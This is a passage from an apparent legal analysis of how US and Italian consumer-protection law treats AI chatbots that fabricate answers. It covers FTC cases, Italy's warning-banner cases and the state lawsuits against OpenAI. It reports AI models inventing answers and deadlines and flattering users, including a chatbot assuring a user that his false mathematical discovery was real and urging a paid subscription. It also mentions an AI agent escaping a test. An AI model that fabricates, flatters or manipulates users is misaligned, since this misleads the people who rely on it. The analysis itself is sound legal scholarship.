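The unit of counting can make as much difference. If each summary contains twenty statements and the company counts severe errors per statement, a rate of 1 in 100,000 means that about one summary in 5,000 contains a severe error. A hospital that assumed the rate was per summary would expect only a twentieth as many faulty summaries.

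A developer can also raise its chatbot's accuracy score by testing it on published exam questions, especially if the answers were in the training text, while customers ask about messy situations that would not appear on an exam. Some questions also have no single right answer. Sayyed makes this point about requests for advice on a marriage or a disputed historical judgment, and it applies to much legal work too. Two lawyers may disagree about whether a claim is likely to succeed, so an accuracy figure for such questions depends on who marked the answers.

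LexisNexis advertised that its legal research tool, Lexis+ AI, provided "hallucination-free" linked legal citations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested Lexis+ AI and tools from its competitor Thomson Reuters on just over 200 legal questions. It counted an answer as a hallucination if the answer was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. By that measure, Lexis+ AI hallucinated in about 17% of its answers, and Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI-Assisted Research in about 33%.

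The result does not quite contradict the advertisement. LexisNexis could reply that it promised only that each linked citation would lead to a real document, and a link can open a real judgment that does not support the sentence citing it. The legal question would be whether lawyers took "hallucination-free" to cover the whole answer, which a survey like the one in *ECM* could settle. Lawyers buy these tools to find out what the cases decided, so a promise limited to working links would be worth much less to many of them.

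The 17% and 33% figures don't measure how often the tools went wrong in everyday use, because the researchers deliberately included difficult questions, some based on false premises. They also tested the tools in 2024, and newer models invent references far less often. A company that cited those results today as evidence of a competitor's current error rate would risk making a deceptive claim itself.

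### Fabrications as evidence, and the Rytr reversal

Of the FTC's cases, the one against Air AI contains the clearest example of a fabricated answer. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (August 2025), Air AI sold coaching, business software and licences to resell its "conversational AI", charging as much as $100,000 for a licence. It advertised that the software could hold phone conversations of 10 to 40 minutes with "infinite memory" and "perfect recall". "Infinite memory" might be puffery in another setting, but Air AI also claimed that the software could do a full-time employee's whole job without training or management, which is a claim about the software's abilities.

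The FTC alleged that the software often could not place calls, book appointments or answer questions accurately. One buyer spent months building an agent to discuss floor plans with a building company's potential customers. The agent read aloud parts of its script that he had not meant it to say, hung up on people, and made up answers to questions he had not covered. He decided he could not show it to the company.

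Those invented answers helped the FTC argue that the product did not work as advertised, but they were a small part of a case mainly about earnings promises and refund guarantees. The agency did not claim that any house buyer had relied on the answers. In March 2026, the FTC asked the court to approve a settlement (*Unopposed Motion to Enter Into Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment*, 2026). According to the FTC, the proposed order includes an $18 million judgment but suspends all but $50,000 of it because the defendants cannot pay the full amount. The order would also ban them from selling business opportunities and from misrepresenting any goods or services.

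DoNotPay, Workado and Air AI all agreed to settle, so none of these cases produced a contested ruling on whether a particular AI claim was puffery or how much testing it needed. A settlement binds only the company that signs it, so the FTC cannot use these orders to seek civil penalties from another developer for making a similar claim.

The agency has also withdrawn from one case that dealt more directly with the content of AI output. Rytr sold a writing assistant that could generate customer reviews. In 2024, the FTC alleged that the tool produced reviews from very little input, with specific details unrelated to anything the user had typed. A shopper who read one online could have been relying on a fabrication. The FTC charged Rytr with giving its subscribers the means to deceive others and with an unfair practice, and the company accepted an order banning it from offering a review generator.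 Ferguson and another commissioner, Melissa Holyoak, dissented.

On 22 December 2025, under Chairman Ferguson, the FTC cancelled that order. It cited President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directs the agency to reconsider orders that unduly burden AI innovation. But much of the reasoning in the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* concerns Section 5 itself. The original complaint did not allege that Rytr had written deceptive marketing, that anyone had published a false review, or that Rytr knew or should have known its users would deceive people. The agency added that a tool with a legitimate use, such as drafting a review for the user to edit, is not inherently deceptive.

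In the same order, the FTC promised to continue holding companies accountable for deceiving consumers about what their generative AI can do, and cited DoNotPay as an example. *FTC Evaluating Deceptive Artificial Intelligence Claims* (DiResta, 2025) reports that Ferguson has called for enforcing existing law when conduct involves AI "no differently than when it does not".

The reversal matters to developers mainly when another business uses their model. If the shoe shop's bot in case A invents a refund rule, the developer that rented out the model has supplied a tool with obvious legitimate uses. After Rytr, the FTC is unlikely to pursue that developer unless it provided deceptive marketing material or had reason to know that the shop would use the model to deceive. In *Rewriting Rytr*, Reed Smith expects the agency to apply this theory of liability more narrowly in general. The reversal doesn't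 help the shop, because the shop itself makes the promise to the customer. State attorneys general can take a different approach from the FTC's, and some have sued over how OpenAI marketed ChatGPT.

### The 98% claim

The developer in case D has a weaker position than Workado had. "98% accuracy" is measurable, and customers would take it seriously, so the puffery defence fails. The developer's own tests showed 81%, so the claim was false and the developer had evidence against it. Bad luck cannot explain the gap, because a chatbot with a true accuracy of 98% would usually answer between about 484 and 496 of 500 questions correctly, and 81% is only 405.

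The developer might argue that the two figures measure different things. Suppose it tested the chatbot on 1,000 questions, and the chatbot answered 827 and declined 173. If 810 answers were right and 17 were wrong, the chatbot answered 81% of all the questions correctly, but 98% of the answers it gave were right. The higher figure could be more useful, because a customer with a legal deadline could be harmed more by the 17 wrong answers than by the 173 refusals.

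That defence would work well for an advertisement stating that "when our chatbot answers, it is right 98% of the time". It works less well for "answers legal questions with 98% accuracy", which some customers would take to mean that the chatbot can answer 98 questions out of 100. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a seller whose claim has more than one reasonable meaning is liable if any of those meanings is false. The developer could have avoided the problem by publishing both figures.

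If the developer had guessed 98% without testing, the FTC could act even if the guess turned out to be right. A private customer in California would have to prove the figure wrong, which could mean paying for a large test of the product.

A customer who received only correct answers could still have lost money, for example by paying more than she would have for a chatbot with 81% accuracy. She would usually have to show such a loss if she sued on her own behalf. If the developer had truthfully advertised 81% accuracy, a customer who received a wrong answer could not base a claim on that figure. She would have to base it on the answer itself or on something else the developer told her or left out.

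## Silence about fabrication and the FTC's line between error and steering

A company can deceive customers without making a false claim, by leaving out a fact they need to avoid a false belief. The main chatbot developers all admit somewhere that their products make mistakes. Disputes about silence therefore concern what else they should disclose, such as how often the chatbot fabricates, on which subjects, and whether the company could have prevented the fabrications.

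### When silence misleads

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, an omission is deceptive if it leaves customers with a false belief that the seller's words or conduct encouraged, but not merely because the missing information would have helped them. Half-truths are the usual example of a deceptive omission. A developer might truthfully advertise that its chatbot answers questions about legal deadlines in seconds, but leave out that it invents one deadline in five.

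Selling a product implies that it is fit for its purpose, so a sale can encourage a false belief even without advertising. The FTC considered the limits of this idea in *International Harvester* (1984), a case about tractors whose petrol could spurt out and catch fire if a driver loosened the fuel cap while the tank was hot. These accidents burned several people and killed at least one. The FTC decided that the manufacturer's silence about the danger was not deceptive, because accidents were so rare that the tractors were still reasonably fit for farm work. But it found the silence unfair, which is a separate violation of Section 5.

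By the same reasoning, whether a developer's silence deceives depends on how often its chatbot fabricates and what the developer sells it for. A chatbot that invents one answer in 100,000 is fit for answering questions. But if a legal chatbot invents one deadline in five, selling it as a way to find deadlines without disclosing this would mislead customers, because it is unfit for that purpose. A general chatbot is harder to judge, since people also buy it to translate letters and plan holidays, and it may do those things well while getting many legal deadlines wrong.

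The FTC also has to establish what customers would believe if the company said nothing. Sayyed notes that the agency can sometimes presume this in omission cases but at other times needs evidence, and cites *Leonard Porter* (1976), in which FTC lawyers argued that tourists would assume unmarked souvenirs sold in Alaska were handmade by Alaska Natives. The agency dismissed the complaint because nobody had shown that tourists assumed this. Most chatbot users have already seen a wrong answer, so a developer that never mentions errors may not mislead them about whether errors happen. They are less likely to know that a chatbot may guess when it lacks an answer, or that it makes more mistakes with dates than with grammar.

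European law focuses more directly on what customers need to know. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a business commits a misleading omission if it leaves out, hides or obscures material information that the average consumer needs for an informed transactional decision, and doing so is likely to change that decision. An authority can therefore start from the missing information, without having to identify an implied promise that the silence made false.

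### Italy's cases against three chatbot companies

Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, which also enforces consumer law, took this approach in June 2025 when it opened an investigation into whether the Chinese developer DeepSeek had failed to warn users that its chatbot might produce false information. ECC-Net Italia's *Artificial Intelligence* lists possible violations of Articles 20, 21 and 22 of the Italian Consumer Code, which ban unfair commercial practices in general and misleading actions and omissions in particular.

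According to Mondaq's *Transparency of Information and Generative Artificial Intelligence*, DeepSeek told users that they were using an AI system and that its replies were "for reference only". The AGCM considered this insufficient. The phrase discourages people from relying on an answer, but does not warn them that the chatbot might have made it up.

The AGCM closed the case on 16 December 2025 after DeepSeek offered binding commitments, and published the decision on 5 January 2026, according to Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek after commitments to warn of AI 'hallucination'* (2026). DeepSeek agreed to display a permanent banner in Italian below the box where users type. According to GALA's article of the same title as Mondaq's, the banner begins "Content generated by AI. Always verify the accuracy of the responses", and the company has 90 days to carry out its commitments. DeepSeek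 also agreed to invest in technology that reduces fabrication, though the AGCM accepted that no current technology can prevent it entirely.

Two similar cases followed. By the end of September 2025, the AGCM had opened an investigation into Scaleup, the Turkish company behind NOVA AI, according to BDK Advokati's *AI hallucinations as a consumer protection issue* (2025). NOVA AI gives users access to several other companies' chatbots through one app. The other case concerned Le Chat, the chatbot of the French developer Mistral. The AGCM closed it on 17 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italy*.

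On 30 April 2026, the Italian Competition Authority (2026) announced the results of all three cases together. Permanent warnings in Italian now appear below the chat windows, and the companies must also warn people, before they buy or register, that answers may be unreliable and need checking. Scaleup must explain that NOVA AI only provides a shared interface and does not combine or process the chatbots' answers. Leaving this out is a different kind of omission, because a customer might then pay for NOVA AI believing that it compares several models' answers and filters out the errors.

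The AGCM found no infringement in any of the cases and, according to PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* (2026), imposed no fines. The cases therefore do not establish that silence about fabrication is unlawful, but they show that a European authority thinks customers should learn about the risk before they sign up. They also show that it can pursue a developer over missing information without proving that a particular false answer harmed anyone.

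### The FTC's draft policy

The FTC has been more concerned with developers that deliberately make answers less accurate. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI* (2026) traces the agency's draft policy to two executive orders. In July 2025, President Trump barred federal agencies from buying AI models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". In December 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the FTC to explain how Section 5 overrides state laws that "require alterations of the truthful outputs of AI models".

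The commissioners approved the draft 2–0 and released it on 1 July 2026. It appeared in the Federal Register six days later, at 91 Fed. Reg. 41638, as the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The public comment period closed on 31 July. The Federal Register still listed the document as a proposal at the end of August, and the FTC does not appear to have issued a final version by early December.

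Steptoe and Arnold & Porter set out the FTC's argument, which has four steps:

1. AI companies have told customers, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems aim to produce the best output possible within technological and resource constraints. The FTC relies on the companies' marketing and on the basic appeal of AI as a tool for solving problems.
2. Customers reasonably believe this. They may expect a system to pursue several aims at once, but they do not expect hidden aims that conflict with their own.
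3. A company that steers its system's answers towards such a hidden aim is therefore likely to be deceiving its customers. The FTC's example is a developer that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers in order to correct "historical injustices".
4. The company's motive is no defence. It may be acting on its own political views, responding to public pressure or trying to comply with a state law.

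A company can avoid liability by disclosing its other aims prominently enough to change what customers expect. Users can also set a different aim themselves. IAPP's *A View from DC* quotes the FTC acknowledging that someone might want inaccurate output, for example as entertainment.

In note 46, on fabrication, the FTC says that false answers caused by technological limits do not "in and of themselves" raise a Section 5 issue, but that misrepresenting how likely they are may. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026) calls this a departure from earlier guidance on banks' chatbots by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency for financial products.

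The note follows from the promise in the first step. A developer that says it aims for the best answer its technology allows has not broken its word if the chatbot fabricates despite the developer's efforts. But that reasoning protects a company only against a claim based on that promise. In case A, the shoe shop promised a 60-day refund, and the limits of language models do not make the promise true. In case D, the developer misstated how often its chatbot is right, which the FTC warns about in the note. In case B, the note would probably protect the developer from the FTC unless it had misled the man about how likely a false legal answer was.

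The note is less clear about a developer that doesn't disclose its error rate at all. The ordinary test for deception covers omissions, so a developer that promotes its chatbot for legal questions without disclosing a high error rate could still be misrepresenting the risk. If the developer has made no claim about legal questions, the FTC would have to rely on the sale alone, as it did unsuccessfully in *International Harvester*.

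### Fabrications that follow from design choices

The FTC's distinction depends on being able to separate technological limits from design decisions. Some fabrications do seem purely technical. ZwillGen cites research in which a language model could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but often couldn't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. No developer chose that weakness, which arises because the model learns associations between words in one direction.

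But whether the model then offers another name or admits that it does not know depends partly on its training. ZwillGen argues that setting the threshold for admitting ignorance is the same kind of "steering" that the FTC condemns elsewhere in the draft. The digital-rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) add in joint comments that nobody can turn a pretrained model into a useful product without making choices, so there is no neutral version for a developer to depart from.

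Under the draft's test, as ZwillGen quotes it, a developer risks liability if it deliberately makes its system "produce a worse output in service of another objective". Suppose a developer has two versions of a chatbot. One guesses whenever it is unsure, and the other answers slightly fewer questions correctly but gives a third as many wrong answers. If the developer releases the guessing version because that version will rank higher in accuracy tests, the developer has arguably accepted worse answers for a higher ranking.

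The developer can reply that users want answers as well as accuracy, and that no single setting suits them all. A guess makes sense when its chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L), where L is the harm of a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a right one. In a pub quiz, L might be a quarter, so the chatbot should guess when that chance is above 20%. For a question about a dismissal deadline, L might be nine, so it should decline to answer when the chance is below 90%. A developer that applies one threshold to every question will serve some users badly without meaning to deceive anyone.

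Training a chatbot to refuse less often raises a similar problem. Developers usually do this to help users, who reasonably complain when a chatbot declines a harmless request. But if the training also discourages "I don't know", the chatbot will replace some admissions of ignorance with fabrications. These fabrications look more like an error than like steering because they are a side effect of an aim users share.

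Training a chatbot to please users comes closer to the FTC's idea of deception. ZwillGen observes that models tend to tell users what they want to hear, because users prefer it. If the man in case B had asked, "I have a year, don't I?", a chatbot with this tendency might have agreed and invented a statute to support the answer. He wanted the correct deadline. A developer that knew about the tendency and kept it because flattered users renew their subscriptions would be putting its own aim ahead of his.

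Even here, the developer has a partial defense, because user ratings are some of its best evidence of what people want, and a flattering model may result from relying on them too heavily. ZwillGen points out that the opposite choice could also get a developer into trouble, because training a model to resist users' opinions could look like overriding their objectives.

The distinction therefore works best if it depends on why the developer made the choice. A developer that traded some accuracy for speed, price or a higher number of useful answers gave customers something in return, and the FTC's own wording allows for "resource constraints". But "technological limits" is a poor description if the developer knowingly kept a setting that made answers worse for its users because this improved its ranking or revenue. This test is consistent with the rule that motive is irrelevant to deception,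 because the FTC says the companies promised to *aim* for the best output, and a developer's actual aims help determine whether that promise is true. The same false deadline could come from either kind of developer, so an investigator would need internal test results and emails to find out what those aims were.

Sayyed wants the FTC to keep note 46 and expand it to make clear that safety training, refusals that match a company's published policies, and ordinary trade-offs between several aims are lawful. That would give developers more certainty. But if "ordinary trade-offs" included every decision about when to guess, a company could describe almost any profitable source of fabrication as a trade-off.

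### Evidence of what users expect

Critics from different political camps object that the FTC has not shown what customers believe. Sayyed complains that it derived one promise for a whole industry from several companies' slogans. The three digital-rights groups note that the FTC cites no survey, study of consumer understanding or complaint data, although it demands evidence from advertisers. They also find that the promises differ. xAI offered "unfiltered answers" from its Grok chatbot, while Anthropic described its Claude models as trained to be "safe, accurate, and secure", so a customer who compared the two would not expect the same product.

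The ACLU (2026), a civil-liberties organisation, disputes the FTC's suggestion that a developer may surprise customers by adjusting a model to comply with a state's anti-discrimination law. It says the agency has no evidence that reasonable people expect AI systems to ignore such laws, and that many people want AI to treat others fairly. Sayyed adds that the FTC's main support for the claim that developers are secretly distorting facts is one news report about an employee's remarks. He suggests that the agency could use its power to demand information from companies before it finalises the policy.

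The FTC's best answer is that a policy statement is not a lawsuit, so it would still have to prove its case against a particular company. Under *Kraft*, it may rely on its own reading of a claim that is reasonably clear. It doesn't need a survey to establish that someone who asks a simple factual question, such as the date of a legal deadline, does not want the company to alter the answer for undisclosed reasons. The FTC's claim about what users expect is much less certain for an essay on a political dispute, and it would need company-by-company evidence there.

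### What counts as accurate

The FTC's test also requires some idea of the best answer. To show how hard it can be to identify one, ZwillGen asked three leading chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the twentieth century. All three included Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King. ChatGPT added Albert Einstein, while Claude and Gemini added Henry Ford. None of these lists is wrong, so an investigator could not use one chatbot's list to show that another's accuracy had been suppressed.

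The digital-rights groups argue that individual facts in an answer can be accurate or inaccurate, but that "accurate" has no clear meaning when applied to a model's behaviour as a whole. They compare this use of the word to calling a search engine's ranking method "accurate". Arnold & Porter expects the industry to raise the same complaint about "truthfulness", "objectivity" and "best output", none of which the draft clearly defines.

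The FTC implies that correcting bias makes a model less accurate. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents low-income consumers, disputes this in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*. ZwillGen offers facial recognition as a counterexample. Early systems learned mostly from white men's faces and worked well on white men, but made more mistakes with women and people with darker skin. Developers improved overall accuracy by correcting the imbalance.

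The most convincing answer to these objections is Sayyed's proposal to limit the policy to things an outsider can verify, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint or consulted the sources it named. Most fabrications fall within that limit because they are false statements of fact, and an outsider can check, for example, whether a statute exists. The objection about accuracy is therefore a serious challenge to the FTC's theory of ideological steering, but it does little to defend a developer whose chatbot invents laws.

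### The First Amendment

The First Amendment prevents the US government from restricting speech because it dislikes the content. Critics of the draft rely mainly on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that social media platforms engage in expression when they choose which posts to display and how. The Court added that the government may not interfere to create what it considers a better balance of views. The ACLU argues that developers make comparable choices when they write rules for their models. For instance, OpenAI instructs ChatGPT in its rules to answer factual questions with evidence-based information from reliable sources.

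The digital-rights groups ask readers to imagine the same policy for newspapers. An agency would announce that newspapers have promised to report the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editing or print a prominent warning. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accuses the FTC of making itself an "arbiter of truth". It compares the draft with a warning the FTC sent in February 2026 about how Apple News selects stories.

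Sayyed is more cautious about how far *Moody* reaches, because the Supreme Court left questions about AI undecided. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a human being has made an expressive choice if a language model decides which posts to remove. The FTC's choice of examples troubles Sayyed more, because they all concern left-wing aims. The agency exempts cybersecurity limits and refusals to produce unprotected content, even though an undisclosed refusal also fails to give users what they asked for. A court could infer that the FTC was using deception law to favour one viewpoint.

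Arnold & Porter says the FTC would probably reply that it is targeting misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect. The digital-rights groups that oppose the draft accept part of this argument. They approve of the FTC's cases against DoNotPay, Workado and Air AI because each concerned what a company told customers about its product. Actions over the 98% claim in case D and the shoe shop's refund promise would raise no greater difficulty, since the shop was also describing the terms of its own sale.

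The one-year deadline in case B is harder, because it is a statement about employment law, and the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that speech does not lose all protection just because it is false. The developer cannot easily defend the deadline as an editorial choice, since nobody at the company wanted to tell the man he had a year. Its better argument is that a government agency with power to punish false answers about the law would soon have to rule on disputed ones, and that developers would respond by making chatbots avoid the subject.

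Requiring more disclosure is safer than punishing answers, but it has limits too. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government may require businesses to give customers "purely factual and uncontroversial information". An order to confess to ideological bias would not qualify. The digital-rights groups suggest disclosures that might, such as the system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot) or a standard sheet of technical facts about each model. They would add benchmark results once researchers have made the tests more reliable. For someone like the man in case B, the most useful fact would be how often the chatbot is wrong about legal deadlines, but few developers could publish an undisputed figure.

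### The clash with state AI laws

The FTC argues that Section 5 overrides a state law that would force a company to deceive its customers. Its main example is Colorado's AI law, which the state has since revised. EPIC, a privacy group, replies in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) that only Congress can displace state AI laws and that Congress has repeatedly declined to do so. Sayyed also thinks there is no conflict under the FTC's own reasoning, because a company can adjust its model as Colorado requires and tell customers that it has done so. Arnold & Porter considers a narrower argument the FTC could make, that state pressure to alter outputs obstructs the purpose of the federal law even where a company could comply with both. Courts would decide the question themselves, and a policy statement binds neither courts nor states.

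### Unfairness and the missed deadline

The FTC could use Section 5's ban on unfair practices against fabrication without finding an implied promise, because a practice can be unfair without misleading anyone. The agency would have to show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

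The three-part unfairness test is strict because the FTC once applied unfairness very broadly. In 1978 it proposed limits on television advertising of sugary food to children. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) recounts that the Washington Post accused the agency of becoming a "great national nanny" and that Congress then restricted its powers. The FTC adopted the test in a 1980 policy statement, and Congress later wrote it into the FTC Act. The agency's 2026 draft takes no position on unfairness. Sayyed approves of this because he thinks receiving an answer one finds politically disagreeable is closer to emotional harm, which the 1980 statement generally excludes, than to substantial injury.

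The man in case B has a more concrete injury. He lost the chance to challenge his dismissal, a challenge that may have been worth months of pay. But one person's loss would rarely justify an FTC case. The agency would have to define a wider practice, such as supplying exact legal deadlines without checking them against a source, and show that the practice had harmed other users or was likely to.

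The closest question is whether he could reasonably have avoided the loss. He could have called an adviser or looked up the statute, and a notice warned him that the chatbot makes mistakes. But the answer looked like a search result, and nothing distinguished it from the correct answers he may have received before. Sayyed, writing about undisclosed design aims, says that competing products do not make an injury avoidable if the practice is hard to detect. The same reasoning helps the man, because he would have had to know that his chatbot was guessing before he could choose one that guessed less.

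The balance of benefits depends on how broadly the FTC defines the practice. If it objects to chatbots answering legal questions at all, the developer can point to everyone who received a correct answer and could not have afforded a lawyer. If it objects only to chatbots giving deadlines that haven't been checked, the comparison is between the same chatbot with and without a safeguard.

Suppose 10,000 users ask about a deadline, and the chatbot gives 8,000 right answers and 2,000 wrong ones. With a safeguard, it gives 7,600 right answers and 600 wrong ones, and tells the other 1,800 users that it is not sure. The safeguard prevents 1,400 wrong answers but also loses 400 right ones. Leaving it out benefits users as a group only if the value of a right answer is more than 3.5 times the harm of a wrong one (1,400 ÷ 400). For legal deadlines that seems unlikely, because a wrong date can make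 someone lose the whole claim, while most people who are told "I'm not sure" only have to make a phone call. The developer could also count the price of the extra computing against the safeguard, but that price would need to be large to change the result.

These figures are invented, and the FTC would need real ones from the developer's tests. It would also face the First Amendment objection again, because an order about legal deadlines would regulate the content of answers. An order requiring the chatbot to check a source before giving a date, or to disclose that it had not, would restrict expression less than a penalty for each false answer.

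The man could not bring this case himself, because only the FTC can enforce Section 5. California's Unfair Competition Law also bans unfair business practices and lets people sue if they have lost money or property because of them. Private plaintiffs can generally recover only what the business took from them, so he might get back his subscription fees but not the value of his dismissal claim.

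## State lawsuits over how ChatGPT was sold

Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June 2026. Eight more states sued on 14 October, Texas sued the same month, and California sued in November. Most of their allegations concern children, addiction, privacy and violence. But several states also accuse OpenAI of selling ChatGPT as reliable, or as able to do expert work, when the company knew that many of ChatGPT's answers were false.

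### What state law adds to Section 5

Many state consumer-protection laws use a basic test taken from Section 5, but they give attorneys general stronger remedies and often let customers sue too. Florida's law shows the main differences.

| | FTC under Section 5 | Florida's attorney general | A Florida customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for a first violation | None in an ordinary case | Up to $10,000 per wilful violation | None |
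| Knowledge | Not needed for liability | Needed only for the penalty | Not needed |
| Reliance | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Loss | Not needed for an order to stop | Not needed for an injunction or penalty | Needed for damages |
| Money for customers | Refunds, usually after a second case | Damages on customers' behalf | Usually the difference between the value promised and the value delivered |

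Under Florida's definition, a company's conduct is "wilful" if the company "knew or should have known" that it was unfair or deceptive. The state therefore does not need evidence that OpenAI intended to mislead people.

The size of a penalty depends on how a court counts violations. Florida says that ChatGPT has millions of users in the state. The maximum penalty would be $10,000 if a judge treated an advertising campaign as one violation, but $10 billion if the judge counted one violation for each of a million users who saw the campaign. Judges can award less than the maximum, but such a wide range gives a company a strong reason to settle.

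Other states differ in their penalties and in what must be proved. Iowa allows penalties of up to $40,000 per violation, and its attorney general can seek refunds or an injunction without proving reliance, loss or knowledge. That exemption does not cover cases about concealed facts, so in Iowa a false claim that a chatbot is reliable is easier to challenge than a failure to disclose that it makes things up. Arizona's attorney general can act even if no one was misled, but a customer who sues there must show reliance and a loss. California's Unfair Competition Law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation.

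Under Florida's statute, courts must also give great weight to the FTC's interpretation of Section 5. If the FTC finalises its draft policy on AI accuracy, OpenAI could cite the policy's note on technological limits, and Florida could respond by citing the same note's warning about misstating how likely fabrications are.

### Florida's case

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, citing advertisements that show ChatGPT doing skilled work. One campaign, "Generations of Farming", promoted it as a tool for running a 2,000-acre farm, including diagnosing crop problems and keeping business records. Another showed it helping a family tamale business with pricing, computer code and mechanical faults. Social media posts encouraged people to use it to manage their health care.

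Florida also quotes more specific claims. OpenAI said its "deep research" feature reads many online sources and produces "cited, structured outputs". It said ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, "notably surpasses human performance" on realistic data science tasks. Altman promoted GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". According to the state, the advertisements did not disclose that ChatGPT can make mistakes or give "hallucinated information".

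To show that ChatGPT is unreliable, Florida cites a study in which AI chatbots misrepresented the news in about 45% of their answers. It lists lawyers whom courts fined after ChatGPT invented cases for them, including one in California fined $10,000. It mentions wrong tax advice that came with the assurance "You do NOT need a CPA" (certified public accountant). In a medical study, two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and the AI told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

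The 45% figure covers several companies' chatbots, so it does not establish ChatGPT's error rate. According to Florida, people in the medical study who used AI got the diagnosis wrong as often as people who diagnosed themselves. That undermines a claim that ChatGPT is a useful medical adviser, but it does not show that using AI made the average person worse off.

Florida would need to show that each advertisement was false for the version of ChatGPT on sale when it ran, because newer models rarely invent references. One of the fines over invented court cases, $5,000 in New York, appears to be the penalty in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), which came well before OpenAI released deep research.

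One of Florida's examples connects false answers directly to a sale. Allan Brooks, who had not finished high school, was discussing mathematics with ChatGPT when it told him that he was close to a historic discovery. It said he would need a paid subscription to develop the theory fully, and he bought one immediately. When he asked whether it was role-playing, it assured him that the discovery was real. He learned weeks later that ChatGPT had made it up. The fabrication influenced his decision to buy the developer's own product, but it is not clear that the one-year deadline in case B influenced such a purchase.

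Two items in Florida's deception claim deal directly with false answers. The state alleges that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe and as capable of complex tasks, "despite knowing it often provides inaccurate, false, or dangerous information". The other items concern ChatGPT's human-like manner, the adequacy of its safety testing and OpenAI's alleged failure to warn of its dangers.

Florida's detailed evidence of what OpenAI knew is mostly about danger. The state cites the 2023 technical report on GPT-4, in which OpenAI acknowledged that the model might give advice on committing crimes, and alleges that the company compressed months of safety testing for GPT-4o into one week. Neither shows how often OpenAI expected false answers. Florida could find better evidence in OpenAI's published research on fabrication, which includes error rates for its own models, but OpenAI could cite the same research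 to argue that it concealed nothing.

Florida is asking the court to bar OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or failing to warn of them, and to hold Altman personally liable. It also seeks civil penalties, damages and the company's gains from the alleged violations. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) describes the suit as welcome proof that existing consumer law has no exemption for AI.

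Florida added a claim for fraudulent misrepresentation, which does require reliance, but limited it to OpenAI's assurances that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers. The accuracy claims therefore depend mainly on the consumer statute. That statute does not cover claims for personal injury or death, which may explain why the state also sued for negligence and product defects.

### The eight October suits

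Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts, and their complaints overlap heavily. *Defective Products* (Kampmark, 2026) summarises the advertising claims they challenge, made since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The states allege that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's ability to manage personal finances, file tax returns and give reliable medical advice. They also object to the claim that it handles complex tasks like "a team of PhD-level experts without the need for human oversight".

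Iowa's lawsuit puts more weight on medical answers than some of the others do. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that it accuses ChatGPT of giving dangerous medical advice. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Iowa also faults the company for failing to provide proper warnings, and that the false medical advice came from earlier reports about the chatbot. One of the private lawsuits Iowa cites concerns a teenager who died after ChatGPT allegedly told him, falsely, that a dangerous combination of drugs was safe.

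Nebraska relies on two general consumer statutes and a newer law on the design of online services for children, according to KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026). The state challenges the marketing of ChatGPT as a "safe tool". That claim is harder to connect to fabrication than a promise of correct tax returns, because a chatbot can be unsafe for a teenager without saying anything false.

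When she announced Iowa's suit, Attorney General Brenna Bird quoted a recent remark by Altman that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. The remark suggests that he expected some harm, but it does not show that OpenAI knew a particular advertisement was misleading.

The eight states want civil penalties, refunds, OpenAI's profits from the alleged deception, and court orders to end it. They also want OpenAI to delete data and disclose when an AI agent escapes from a test. Arkansas is asking for $10,000 per violation and a pause in testing advanced models until independent monitors have verified OpenAI's safeguards (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). The pause would do little for someone who received a wrong tax answer from a model already on sale.

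OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that "no system can be perfect" and that the company would keep building safeguards. He also called for policies that apply to the whole AI industry instead of one company. The rest of OpenAI's response, as Levy reports it, was that ChatGPT is for users aged 13 and over, that those under 18 need a parent's permission, and that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on it. None of this addresses the allegation that OpenAI oversold ChatGPT's accuracy to adults.

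### Texas and California

Texas, which had already settled with Pieces over the hallucination rates the company advertised, also sued OpenAI and Altman. According to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*, the state alleges that they sold a chatbot that often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children. Harmful advice can be accurate, as when a chatbot correctly explains how to hide alcohol from a parent. To win a case about fabrication, Texas would have to separate the false answers from the accurate but dangerous ones.

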